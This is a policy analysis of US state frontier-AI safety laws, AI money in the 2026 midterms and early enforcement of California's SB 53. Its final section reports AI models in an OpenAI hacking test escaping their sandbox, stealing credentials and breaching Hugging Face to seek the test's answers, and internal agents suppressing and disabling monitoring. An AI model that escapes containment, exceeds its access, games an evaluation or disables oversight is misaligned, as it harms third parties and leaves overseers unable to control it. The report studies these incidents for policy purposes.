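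Some people in politics think intense voters count for far more than other voters. Brad Carson, who leads Public First, a network of groups that supports AI safety rules, told his followers that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", however few they are. Hashim and colleagues add that gun safety and abortion have never been top-five issues for most voters, yet their single-issue supporters can swing elections. That is a fair point about close races and low-turnout primaries, but those blocs took decades to organize, and an AI bloc hardly existed before 2026.

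### Campaigns bet on the issue

Candidates acted as though AI influenced votes. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for technology companies, counted 136 races for federal office or governor in which ads promised to hold the industry to account (*The AI Election*, 2026). Some estimates put the cost of those ads at $60 million. From 2020 to 2024, Democrats and their allies ran two ads that mentioned Big Tech. According to Hashim and colleagues, technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending in 2026, just ahead of crime.

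Tech Oversight argues that campaigns test a message before they spend heavily on it, so more than 130 of them would not have made the same mistake. But the most common messages tied data centers to the cost of living, or technology money to corruption. Catastrophic risk was a minor theme. It appeared, for example, in a Montana ad in which the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction.

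The ads may not have worked, either. Reason cites one analysis in which Democrats who emphasized data centers in their ads did worse than Democrats who did not. Reason's explanation is that Republicans had also turned against data centers, so Democrats could not set themselves apart on the issue. The result could also arise because campaigns advertise most in the hardest races.

One state official, Florida's attorney general James Uthmeier, went beyond advertising a position and used his lawsuit against OpenAI in his campaign ads. Voters may know as little about a lawsuit as about a statute, but a company has to respond to a lawsuit.

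### Who paid

Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Gage lists its largest donors as the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave another $25 million with Anna Brockman. Leading the Future wants a single federal law to preempt the states' AI laws.

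Public First launched months later to oppose it. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that none of the money be spent on elections.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million (42%) to support or oppose one candidate, Alex Bores. The industry pulled back after the primaries, and by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and held $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Its filings show no new donations in the third quarter, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs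 gain ground* (2026).

By 6 November, groups that favor AI rules had outspent the industry. Gage puts the total for AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the industry's side and $44.4 million from safety groups and populist critics of AI. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives $250 million for cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together and $170 million for cryptocurrency alone, which leaves about $80 million for AI, close to Gage's figure.

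The safety groups' money weakens the case that elections favor symbolic laws, because such donors follow the details of bills, as Mayhew's postal unions did. But these sums come from federal records, so they show how donors rewarded and punished candidates for Congress and leave out spending on state legislative races. Most of the money also arrived after California and New York had passed their first frontier safety laws, so it cannot have caused them.

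### Two sponsors who ran for Congress

Scott Wiener and Alex Bores announced their campaigns for the US House in the same week of October 2025, as Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* noted. Newsom had signed Wiener's SB 53 less than a month earlier. Bores's bill, the RAISE Act, had passed the New York legislature and was awaiting the governor's decision.

Wiener had presented SB 53 as commonsense guardrails that would leave room for innovation. He ran for the San Francisco seat Nancy Pelosi had held since 1987. No result could show much about whether SB 53 won votes, because San Francisco voters already knew Wiener for a decade of work on housing and other matters, and many of them work for the companies the law covers.

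Bores is a better test because he made AI central to his campaign and his opponents spent as though it were the central issue. He was one of nine candidates in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. In Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*, he argued that Democrats had no coherent message on AI because nobody had set out a clear vision. He also presented the industry's opposition as part of his appeal, advertising his "willingness to stand up" to the political influence that wanted nothing to happen, by which he meant Leading the Future's donors.

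Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. Leading the Future worked to defeat him and Public First worked to elect him, so the $21.3 million was spent on both sides, and nobody can say how the vote would have gone without it. He told Sledge afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

His defeat matters for the electoral theory whether or not the industry's money caused it, because a super PAC that punishes one sponsor also warns the others. This raises the penalty for a strong bill above the 6 points the model assumes, and other legislators may respond by writing weaker bills or none. The warning lost some force by November, when the industry had stopped spending in most close races.

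### Two governors with an eye on 2028

Gavin Newsom could not run for governor again and did not face voters in 2026, but he was already a presumptive presidential candidate. On 18 September, a week after signing two bills on independent verification, he issued an executive order on independent auditors and "kill switches" for shutting down AI systems. His office said he was "once again taking the lead to strengthen AI safety for all Americans".

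Curi reports that Kamala Harris, another possible candidate, called for slowing down advanced AI shortly before Newsom's order, and that Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker promoted his state's AI law on the same day as the order. While promoting it, Pritzker mocked Trump's remark that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Congresswoman Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, calls the Illinois law the first in the nation to require annual independent safety audits of frontier developers.

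Three likely rivals took positions on AI within days of each other, probably both because they were competing for the same primary voters and because they were responding to the same news. AI executives had been calling for a slowdown that month, and Congress was arguing about audits and kill switches.

The governors risked little politically by taking these positions. Curi describes California as largely aligned with the labs it regulates, two of which had endorsed the bills that Newsom signed. The model predicts this kind of low-risk publicity. But Anthropic also backed a Massachusetts bill that would go further than the Illinois law, so a regulated company's endorsement does not prove that a law is weak.

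Pritzker was running for a third term in November. Illinois leans heavily Democratic and the year favored Democrats almost everywhere, so his vote share is no better a measure of the AI law's appeal than Wiener's.

### What November decided

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that they took at least seven Senate seats, more than two dozen House districts, and the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia and Iowa from Republicans. The winning candidates for governor in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had taken hard lines on data centers, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

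Candidates who promised rules on AI won, as Trahan concludes, but so did nearly every kind of Democrat, and opposing data centers did not protect an unpopular incumbent. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, lost and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, won, although Mills notes that both had grown more skeptical of data centers as the election approached.

The safety groups' record should be read with the same caution. Gage reports that all eleven candidates targeted by two populist anti-AI groups lost. Leading the Future lost the only competitive general election race it entered, the Senate race in South Carolina. White shows that such tallies can mean little. Cryptocurrency's main super PAC boasted of winning about 92% of its races, but it won all 74 in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Similarly, a group that targeted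 vulnerable Republicans in 2026 would have had a good record even if it had changed no votes.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged the morning after the election that AI had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. Most of the survey evidence supports him, including the single-issue polls and the CBS finding about Republicans who disliked data centers. The 56% in the NBC exit poll measures concern, not a change of vote. A Hart Research poll did give Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). But an advocacy group, Climate Power, published that poll, and voters can prefer a party on an issue without voting because of it. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, suggest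 that AI might have mattered indirectly by feeding anger about prices and corruption.

The ballot measures are the clear exception. The side opposing data center development won 40 of 41 local contests, losing only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement. Mills breaks the 40 down into 27 approved measures that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and 13 rejected measures that would have helped to build them. Hashim's count of restrictions that passed, made on the first morning after the vote, was higher, at over 30. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

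In a ballot measure, people vote on the rule itself, and they can picture the building and the electricity bill. Under those conditions *q* is high, and voters chose binding rules. A frontier safety law is harder to picture, and the public never votes on its text.

### What moved the four

Ambition for higher office fits all four men. AI gave each of them a popular subject to campaign on while Washington did little.

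Their conduct also suggests that Wiener and Bores believed in their bills to some extent. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024, when far fewer voters were thinking about AI, and fought the industry over it. After Newsom vetoed it, he came back with another bill. He had wanted Pelosi's seat for years, so the early start does not rule out ambition, but a sponsor who only wanted a headline could have got one with less effort. Bores trained as a computer scientist and kept to a subject that made him the industry's main target. He may have wanted the fight for its publicity, but that would have been a hard way to get it.

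Newsom's motives are harder to judge. Signing SB 1047 in 2024 would have been good publicity for a governor with national ambitions, but he vetoed it, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. Two years later, with the public more alarmed and two leading companies in favor, he signed further bills and ordered officials to carry them out faster. His record fits a politician who follows votes and donors, but it also fits one who thought the first bill was badly designed and the later ones were better.

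Four famous cases are also a poor guide to the country's 7,386 state legislators. Reporters cover sponsors who run for higher office, so any list of well-known sponsors will be full of ambitious people, whatever motivates the other sponsors.

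## How much do the laws on the most capable models require?

Scott Wiener's first frontier safety bill, SB 1047, would have required more of AI developers than any state law enacted since. The laws that followed kept much of the paperwork it required but dropped most of its provisions for checking compliance and punishing violations. That makes them look symbolic, though some of the changes had respectable reasons and Illinois has since restored one of the checks.

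### SB 1047 and the veto

According to California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), SB 1047 would have covered models that took about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and be able to shut the whole system down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and make reasonable efforts to install safeguards. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

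Developers would have had to hire independent auditors to check their compliance. The attorney general could have demanded unredacted records, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards and updated the list of models covered. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have needed procedures to find out whether a customer meant to train a covered model.

If a model caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, its developer could be fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offense. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million.

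In his September 2024 veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill was not based on evidence about where AI was heading. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable".

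The complaint about size also applies to SB 53, the law he signed a year later. It uses the same computing threshold and puts its main duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it too leaves out small but dangerous models. Three business groups made this point to the committee, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer of influential models.

The complaint about evidence fits Newsom's later conduct better. After the veto he commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), was based on a principle of "trust but verify", under which developers manage the risks but must disclose what they are doing, and outsiders have ways to check. SB 53 follows the report on disclosure, incident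 reporting and whistleblower protection, but mostly not on verification.

### What SB 53 asks of a developer

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

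The framework must describe how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, how it responds, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The law does not set any of these standards, so a developer could choose a high threshold for "dangerous" and still comply fully.

With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers below the revenue line publish much less, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

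### What SB 53 lost

SB 53 was considerably stronger in the summer of 2025 than in its final form. The table compares earlier versions with the final text, using the committee's July and September analyses.

| Provision | Earlier versions | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly, from 2030 | None |
| Revenue at which the main duties begin | $100 million | $500 million |
| Highest penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
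| Changing who the law covers | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Theft of a model | Reportable in itself | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Risks from internal use | Published | Sent to the state in confidence |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for safety risks |
| False statements about risk | Prohibited | Prohibited unless reasonable and made in good faith |

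The change to incident reports may matter most. If thieves copied a frontier model and kept it for later use, the July text would have required the developer to tell the state within 15 days. The final text requires a report only once the theft has led to a death or injury. It also drops the requirement to report a loss of control that damages only property, unless the damage reaches the $1 billion threshold for catastrophe or the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

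Smaller cuts affected outside testers. The July text would have required developers to disclose how much access they gave a tester before release and whether they had restricted what the tester could say. The final text requires them to disclose only how far outsiders were involved. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections, so outside testers lost that coverage.

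According to the committee, legislators narrowed the bill to address "opposition concerns", but its analysis didn't link each cut to a particular group. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless it was amended. The last three thanked Wiener for the latest changes and asked for more, including 60 days to fix a violation before facing a penalty. They called a $1 million fine for what could be a paperwork error excessive. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) also reported that the bill became weaker after the technology industry lobbied.

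The industry did not get everything it wanted, and it did not welcome every change. The committee itself proposed the $100 million revenue threshold, to spare startups. Legislators raised it to $500 million, although the three business groups objected to any threshold based on company size and the working group had also warned against one. Two other changes made the bill stricter, as the casualty threshold fell from 100 people to 50 and the final text explicitly requires developers to comply with their own frameworks.

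Anthropic was the only frontier developer among the registered supporters of SB 53. In its letter, Anthropic praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and said the requirements would formalize what it and many of its competitors already did. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

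Wiener's statement for the bill partly fits Edelman's view that minor provisions get the most publicity. One of the five achievements it lists is CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, but the law creates only a consortium to plan the cluster, and only once the legislature provides money. The other four are the framework, the incident reports and two protections for whistleblowers, which are the law's main duties. The statement does not mention, however, that an audit requirement had been dropped from the bill a few days earlier.

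### New York moves to California's text

The RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 was much closer to SB 1047. It would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, the same amounts SB 1047 would have set for a model that used $100 million of computing. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California.

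Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators pass an amendment she had negotiated with them. The amendment adopted California's definitions, including the $500 million revenue line, removed the ban on dangerous releases, and cut the fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes the result as a rapid case of the "Sacramento Effect", in which other governments adopt California's rules. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Unlike California, it also requires developers to register with the state and has an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

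Hochul was due to face voters in November 2026, and a governor in that position could sign a well-known safety bill for the headline and quietly remove the parts that worried the industry. There are more flattering explanations. Companies have less to complain about when the two laws they must follow share the same definitions, and President Trump had signed his order against burdensome state AI laws the same month she signed the bill. Either motive would lead to the same text. New York's adoption of another state's weaker law shows that a state can lose provisions it has already passed when it copies.

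### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois also copied other states, but its law goes further. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026). *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Latham & Watkins, finds the law's definitions materially identical to those of California and New York. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and the fines match New York's.

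The new element is a yearly audit, starting in 2028. The auditor must have experience with frontier model safety and no financial interest in the developer. The developer pays the auditor, but cannot make payment depend on the result. The developer must show the auditor unredacted documents, though it can restrict copying and require the auditor to work on its premises. It must publish a redacted copy of the audit report and a summary within 30 days of receiving the report.

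An auditor under this law checks compliance, which is narrower than checking safety. For example, a framework might promise to run a certain test for knowledge of biological weapons and to add safeguards if a model scores above 60. The auditor would check that the developer ran the test and added any safeguards the score required. The auditor's main job would not include judging whether the test is good or whether 60 is the right threshold.

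Illinois legislators clarified the audit requirement during negotiations but kept it in the bill. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of company secrets addressed concerns from Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency management agency. Legislators also moved the main start date from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue.

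OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. The House passed it unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. In the model of the sponsor's choice, such endorsements remove the extra political penalty for a strong bill, so a sponsor will prefer one even when hardly any voters are paying attention. Illinois legislators could vote for audits in an election year without angering the companies best placed to punish them.

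### Massachusetts would test the models themselves

Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment proposed by Senator Rush, would make large developers hire outside evaluators to assess their models for each kind of catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days. The evaluators would have access to the developer's most capable models, including unreleased ones, and could question its staff. Unlike the Illinois auditor, they would say whether they disagreed with the company's risk estimate. They would publish their reports themselves.

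Evaluators would also have to assess how well the models can automate AI research, and whether that ability makes catastrophes more likely or monitoring harder. None of the enacted laws singles out that risk. Developers would have to publish a risk report every 180 days with enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion. They would also have to undergo a yearly compliance audit like the one in Illinois.

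The proposal's funding and schedule are weak points. Developers would pay the evaluators unless the state found another source of money, and state funding depends on a later appropriation. Both the audits and the evaluations would begin on 1 January 2027 or soon after a company first qualifies. When California legislators considered audits, they gave a new auditing industry until 2030 to develop, and Latham & Watkins expect a shortage of auditors even for Illinois's 2028 deadline. An unqualified evaluator who approves a dangerous model might do more harm than no evaluator, a concern similar to Newsom's about false security.

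Companies that had agreed on Illinois split over Massachusetts. Anthropic backed the proposal while OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information. OpenAI wrote to legislators in August asking them to copy Illinois. Two trade associations, CCIA and SIIA (2026), had objected in July to the audit requirements in the House's version of the package. OpenAI's position suggests that it expects outside testing of its models to burden it in ways that a compliance audit would not. Anthropic might support the tests out of conviction, because its rivals would find them harder, or both.

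Anthropic's employees have also given more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and political committees (Beale 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*). The sum is small, but these donors probably know what is in the bill.

The Senate passed the AI rules on 24 July as part of a $575.4 million economic development package (*Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, Daily Hampshire Gazette, 2026). A conference committee must now reconcile the package with the House's version. New rules let legislators vote on such deals after the old deadline of 31 July (Healy, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*, 2026). Lawmakers were still weighing the AI rules at the end of October, and neither chamber held a recorded vote in the last week of November (Katzen, *Beacon Hill Roll Call*, 2026). There was no sign of a deal by early December. If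 the chambers don't agree before a new legislature takes office in January 2027, the bill dies.

### The five texts side by side

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts Senate text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | 2027, main duties in 2028 | Under negotiation |
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | As in California | As in California | Large frontier developers |
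| Central duty | Prevent unreasonable risk and be able to shut models down | Publish and follow a framework | Publish and follow a framework | Publish and follow a framework | Publish a risk report every 180 days, besides other disclosures |
| Outside check | Independent audit | None | None | Yearly compliance audit | Yearly compliance audit, and evaluation of models every 120 days |
| Highest penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | None in the amendment |
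| Enforcer and resources | Attorney general and a new board | Attorney general, with no fee on developers | Attorney general and an oversight office | Attorney general, with fees on large developers | Attorney general, with evaluator funding left to a later appropriation |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks across these states and Michigan. Sarah Lightner, a Michigan Republican, introduced a bill in 2025 that included outside audits. A company that builds one compliance program for the strictest of the enacted laws will meet most of the others. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* mentions a possible "de facto" national standard, and legislators told Dougherty that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the American AI market.

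A fixed revenue threshold will cover more companies as the industry grows. Capitol Wolf's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes one observer who thinks $500 million is "actually not that much money" for an AI company. The computing threshold could cover less over time, as the California committee noted, because more efficient training may let developers build a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Legislators will have to adjust the computing threshold, since the attorney general no longer can.

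### The price of a broken promise

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue promises in its framework to finish certain safety tests before each release. It then skips them to launch a month early, which brings in an extra $100 million.

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. That is 0.002% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion, and 0.2% for the smallest company with the law's main duties, which takes in just over $500 million. If the larger developer saved $100 million by skipping ten tests, and the attorney general persuaded a court to count each skipped test as a violation, the developer would owe $10 million and still have saved $90 million overall.

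The fine is also uncertain. Only the attorney general can sue for it, and without audits the office depends on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions to find violations, as ARI points out. If it discovers and proves one such violation in four, the expected fine for each is $250,000.

A higher cap would not have changed the calculation much, since the $10 million fine in New York's original bill is a tenth of what this developer gains. SB 1047's fines could have reached $100 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, but they applied only after a model had done harm or put the public in imminent danger, so skipping the tests would not have been enough to trigger them. Its successor, SB 53, is stricter on this point because it penalizes a broken promise before anyone gets hurt.

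Changing the promise would be even cheaper for the developer. SB 53 lets a company revise its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company could drop the tests from its framework, launch the model, and publish its justification a few weeks later without breaking the law. The threat of a fine may also encourage companies to promise less from the start.

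So if SB 53 deters anyone, it must do so mostly through reputation and private lawsuits. The law adds to these existing pressures by requiring a company to publish its commitments and explain any retreat from them. After an accident, a victim's lawyers would look for tests that the company had promised and skipped.

### Existing practice or new evidence?

Critics of SB 53 say it requires what companies already did voluntarily, and the law's supporters and the companies' friends hardly dispute this. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says much of the law codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow, and Anthropic's letter said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had approaches like its own. If that is right, the framework requirement changed little when it took effect.

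Anthropic replies that voluntary practice might not last. As models become more powerful and competition sharpens, a company could be tempted to cut back its safety work and disclosures, which would put pressure on its rivals to do the same. A legal minimum prevents that. This is a good argument for a rule that companies cannot easily loosen, but a weaker one for SB 53, which lets them rewrite their own commitments, though they must still publish something.

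Defenders of SB 53 argue instead that its disclosures will produce the evidence that later rules need. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), describes a dilemma in which a state may lock in rules that don't work if it regulates too early, but may act too late if it waits for proof. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by having companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies can then verify what the companies say. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank AEI, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

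The working group had argued for disclosure by citing tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and cancer, harming the public. AI developers similarly know more about their models than anyone else does, and a law that makes them write down what they know could help the public find out sooner.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the state learns anything it would not otherwise have known. Published frameworks add little, since the leading companies already published them. The confidential summaries of internal risk are more promising, because companies often use their most capable models internally before anyone outside sees them. Incident reports should be the richest source, but the cuts of 2025 left out most near misses, which provide the evidence while catastrophes remain rare. The legislature also gets little detail, because the yearly summaries it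 receives from 2027 combine the incidents and leave out the companies' names.

Ziosi and colleagues accept part of this. They write that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. They call SB 53 a "critical first step" and say it should not be the final chapter. Several of them have a stake in its success. Cuéllar helped lead the working group and has since joined Anthropic, another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and one of the report's advisers is now at OpenAI. Their argument may still be right, and few people know the subject better, but outsiders should give more weight to what the disclosures turn out to contain than to the group's own assessment.

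### Scoring the laws for symbolism

The table below applies the feature test to the five texts. The scores are judgments, and "weak" means a sign of a symbolic law.

| Feature | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Illinois | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Duty | Strong | Middling | Middling | Middling | Middling |
| Checking | Strong | Weak | Weak | Middling | Strong |
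| Penalty | Middling | Weak | Weak | Weak | Unsettled |
| Enforcement | Strong | Weak | Middling | Middling | Middling |

All five measures bind the companies that build the most powerful models, so none is the emptiest kind of symbolic law. Their duties score in the middle because each developer writes the framework it must follow. SB 1047's penalties score no higher than the middle because they came so late, and Massachusetts has not yet settled its penalties.

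SB 53 does worst, with three weak scores. On paper it is close to a symbolic law, because a company could ignore parts of its own framework, the state would probably not find out, and any fine would be trivial. The RAISE Act is slightly better because New York has an office whose job is to look for violations. Illinois has the least symbolic of the three enacted laws. Its weak fines matter less because a public report that a company broke its own safety rules could hurt the company more than a $3 million fine.

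SB 53 has two features that support calling it a "first step." From 1 January 2027, the emergency office must report on incidents each year, and the Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether the law's definitions still fit. A third, the attorney general's power to change who the law covers, was dropped, so legislators would have to pass a new bill to tighten the law, and they would face the same lobbyists.

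## Have the laws been enforced?

The electoral theory predicts that legislators will spend little on enforcing a law, because they get most of the credit when the governor signs it. If the theory is right, few cases will be brought under the new AI safety laws, and the offices responsible for enforcing them will be short of staff and money. A fine, a court order or a well-funded investigation under one of these laws would be evidence against the theory.

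California's SB 53 is the only frontier safety law that has been in force long enough to test. It took effect on 1 January 2026, a year before New York's and Illinois's laws. In February a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it, and in July OpenAI lost control of some of its own models, which is one of the dangers listed in the law.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, saw no sign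 that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that this model lacked it. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found them unambiguous. OpenAI also said it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work.

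The dispute is hard to settle because OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and ran the tests that decided whether it applied. Even if the clarification changed the framework, SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework as long as it publishes the change. Critics could answer that a passage in a model's safety report is not a revised framework, and a judge might agree. But OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting one sentence in time. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

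The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny whether it was investigating. Prosecutors usually answer this way, so the reply is not evidence of indifference. In September, the office announced a formal investigation of OpenAI, which concerned the events of July.

An auditor of the kind Illinois will require would have had to decide which side was right, and the public would have seen at least part of the findings. Still, SB 53 was an improvement. Before 2026 the Midas Project could have accused OpenAI only of breaking a voluntary promise, but under the law it could make a legal claim that the company felt it had to answer.

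### Why the Hugging Face break-in did not count

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes an internal test in July of how good OpenAI's models were at hacking, run with the usual safety filters switched off. The models were in a "sandbox", a closed computing environment whose only route to the internet was a service that fetched software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research network, and reached one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials and other methods to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI, the models had inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to the test.

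Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own test. Its investigators found that the intruder had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI announced its part in the incident on 21 July.

Under SB 53, OpenAI had to report the break-in only if it was a "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines four kinds of incident, and the break-in does not clearly fit any of them.

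| What the law counts | Did the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), resulting in death or injury | No, because nobody died or suffered an injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there was no death or injury |
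| A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior | Arguable |

KQED explains the gap partly by saying that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that. It applies only to the fourth kind of incident, and only when the developer designed the evaluation to bring out deception against itself. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. As KQED observes, OpenAI told the models to hack but did not tell them to leave the test environment.

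So the exclusion may not have protected OpenAI, but the rest of the definition probably did. Exploiting a software flaw is not obviously "deceptive". The developer is also the first to judge whether an incident shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and nobody outside the company would know if it decided wrongly.

*OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (The Next Web, 2026), which relays reporting by Politico, also concludes that the break-in fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days. In August, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or testing.

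In 2025, legislators cut from SB 53 a duty to report a loss of control that damaged only property. That duty would have come closer to covering the incident, since the final law defines property to include intangible property. It is debatable whether an intruder who reads a dataset has "damaged" it, but OpenAI's lawyers would at least have had to consider the question.

A later episode fits the law better. In early October, OpenAI reported that AI agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That sounds much more like getting around a developer's monitoring, and it happened outside an evaluation. OpenAI could still argue that the agents weren't deceptive or that catastrophic risk didn't increase. The public cannot tell whether the company filed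 a report because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

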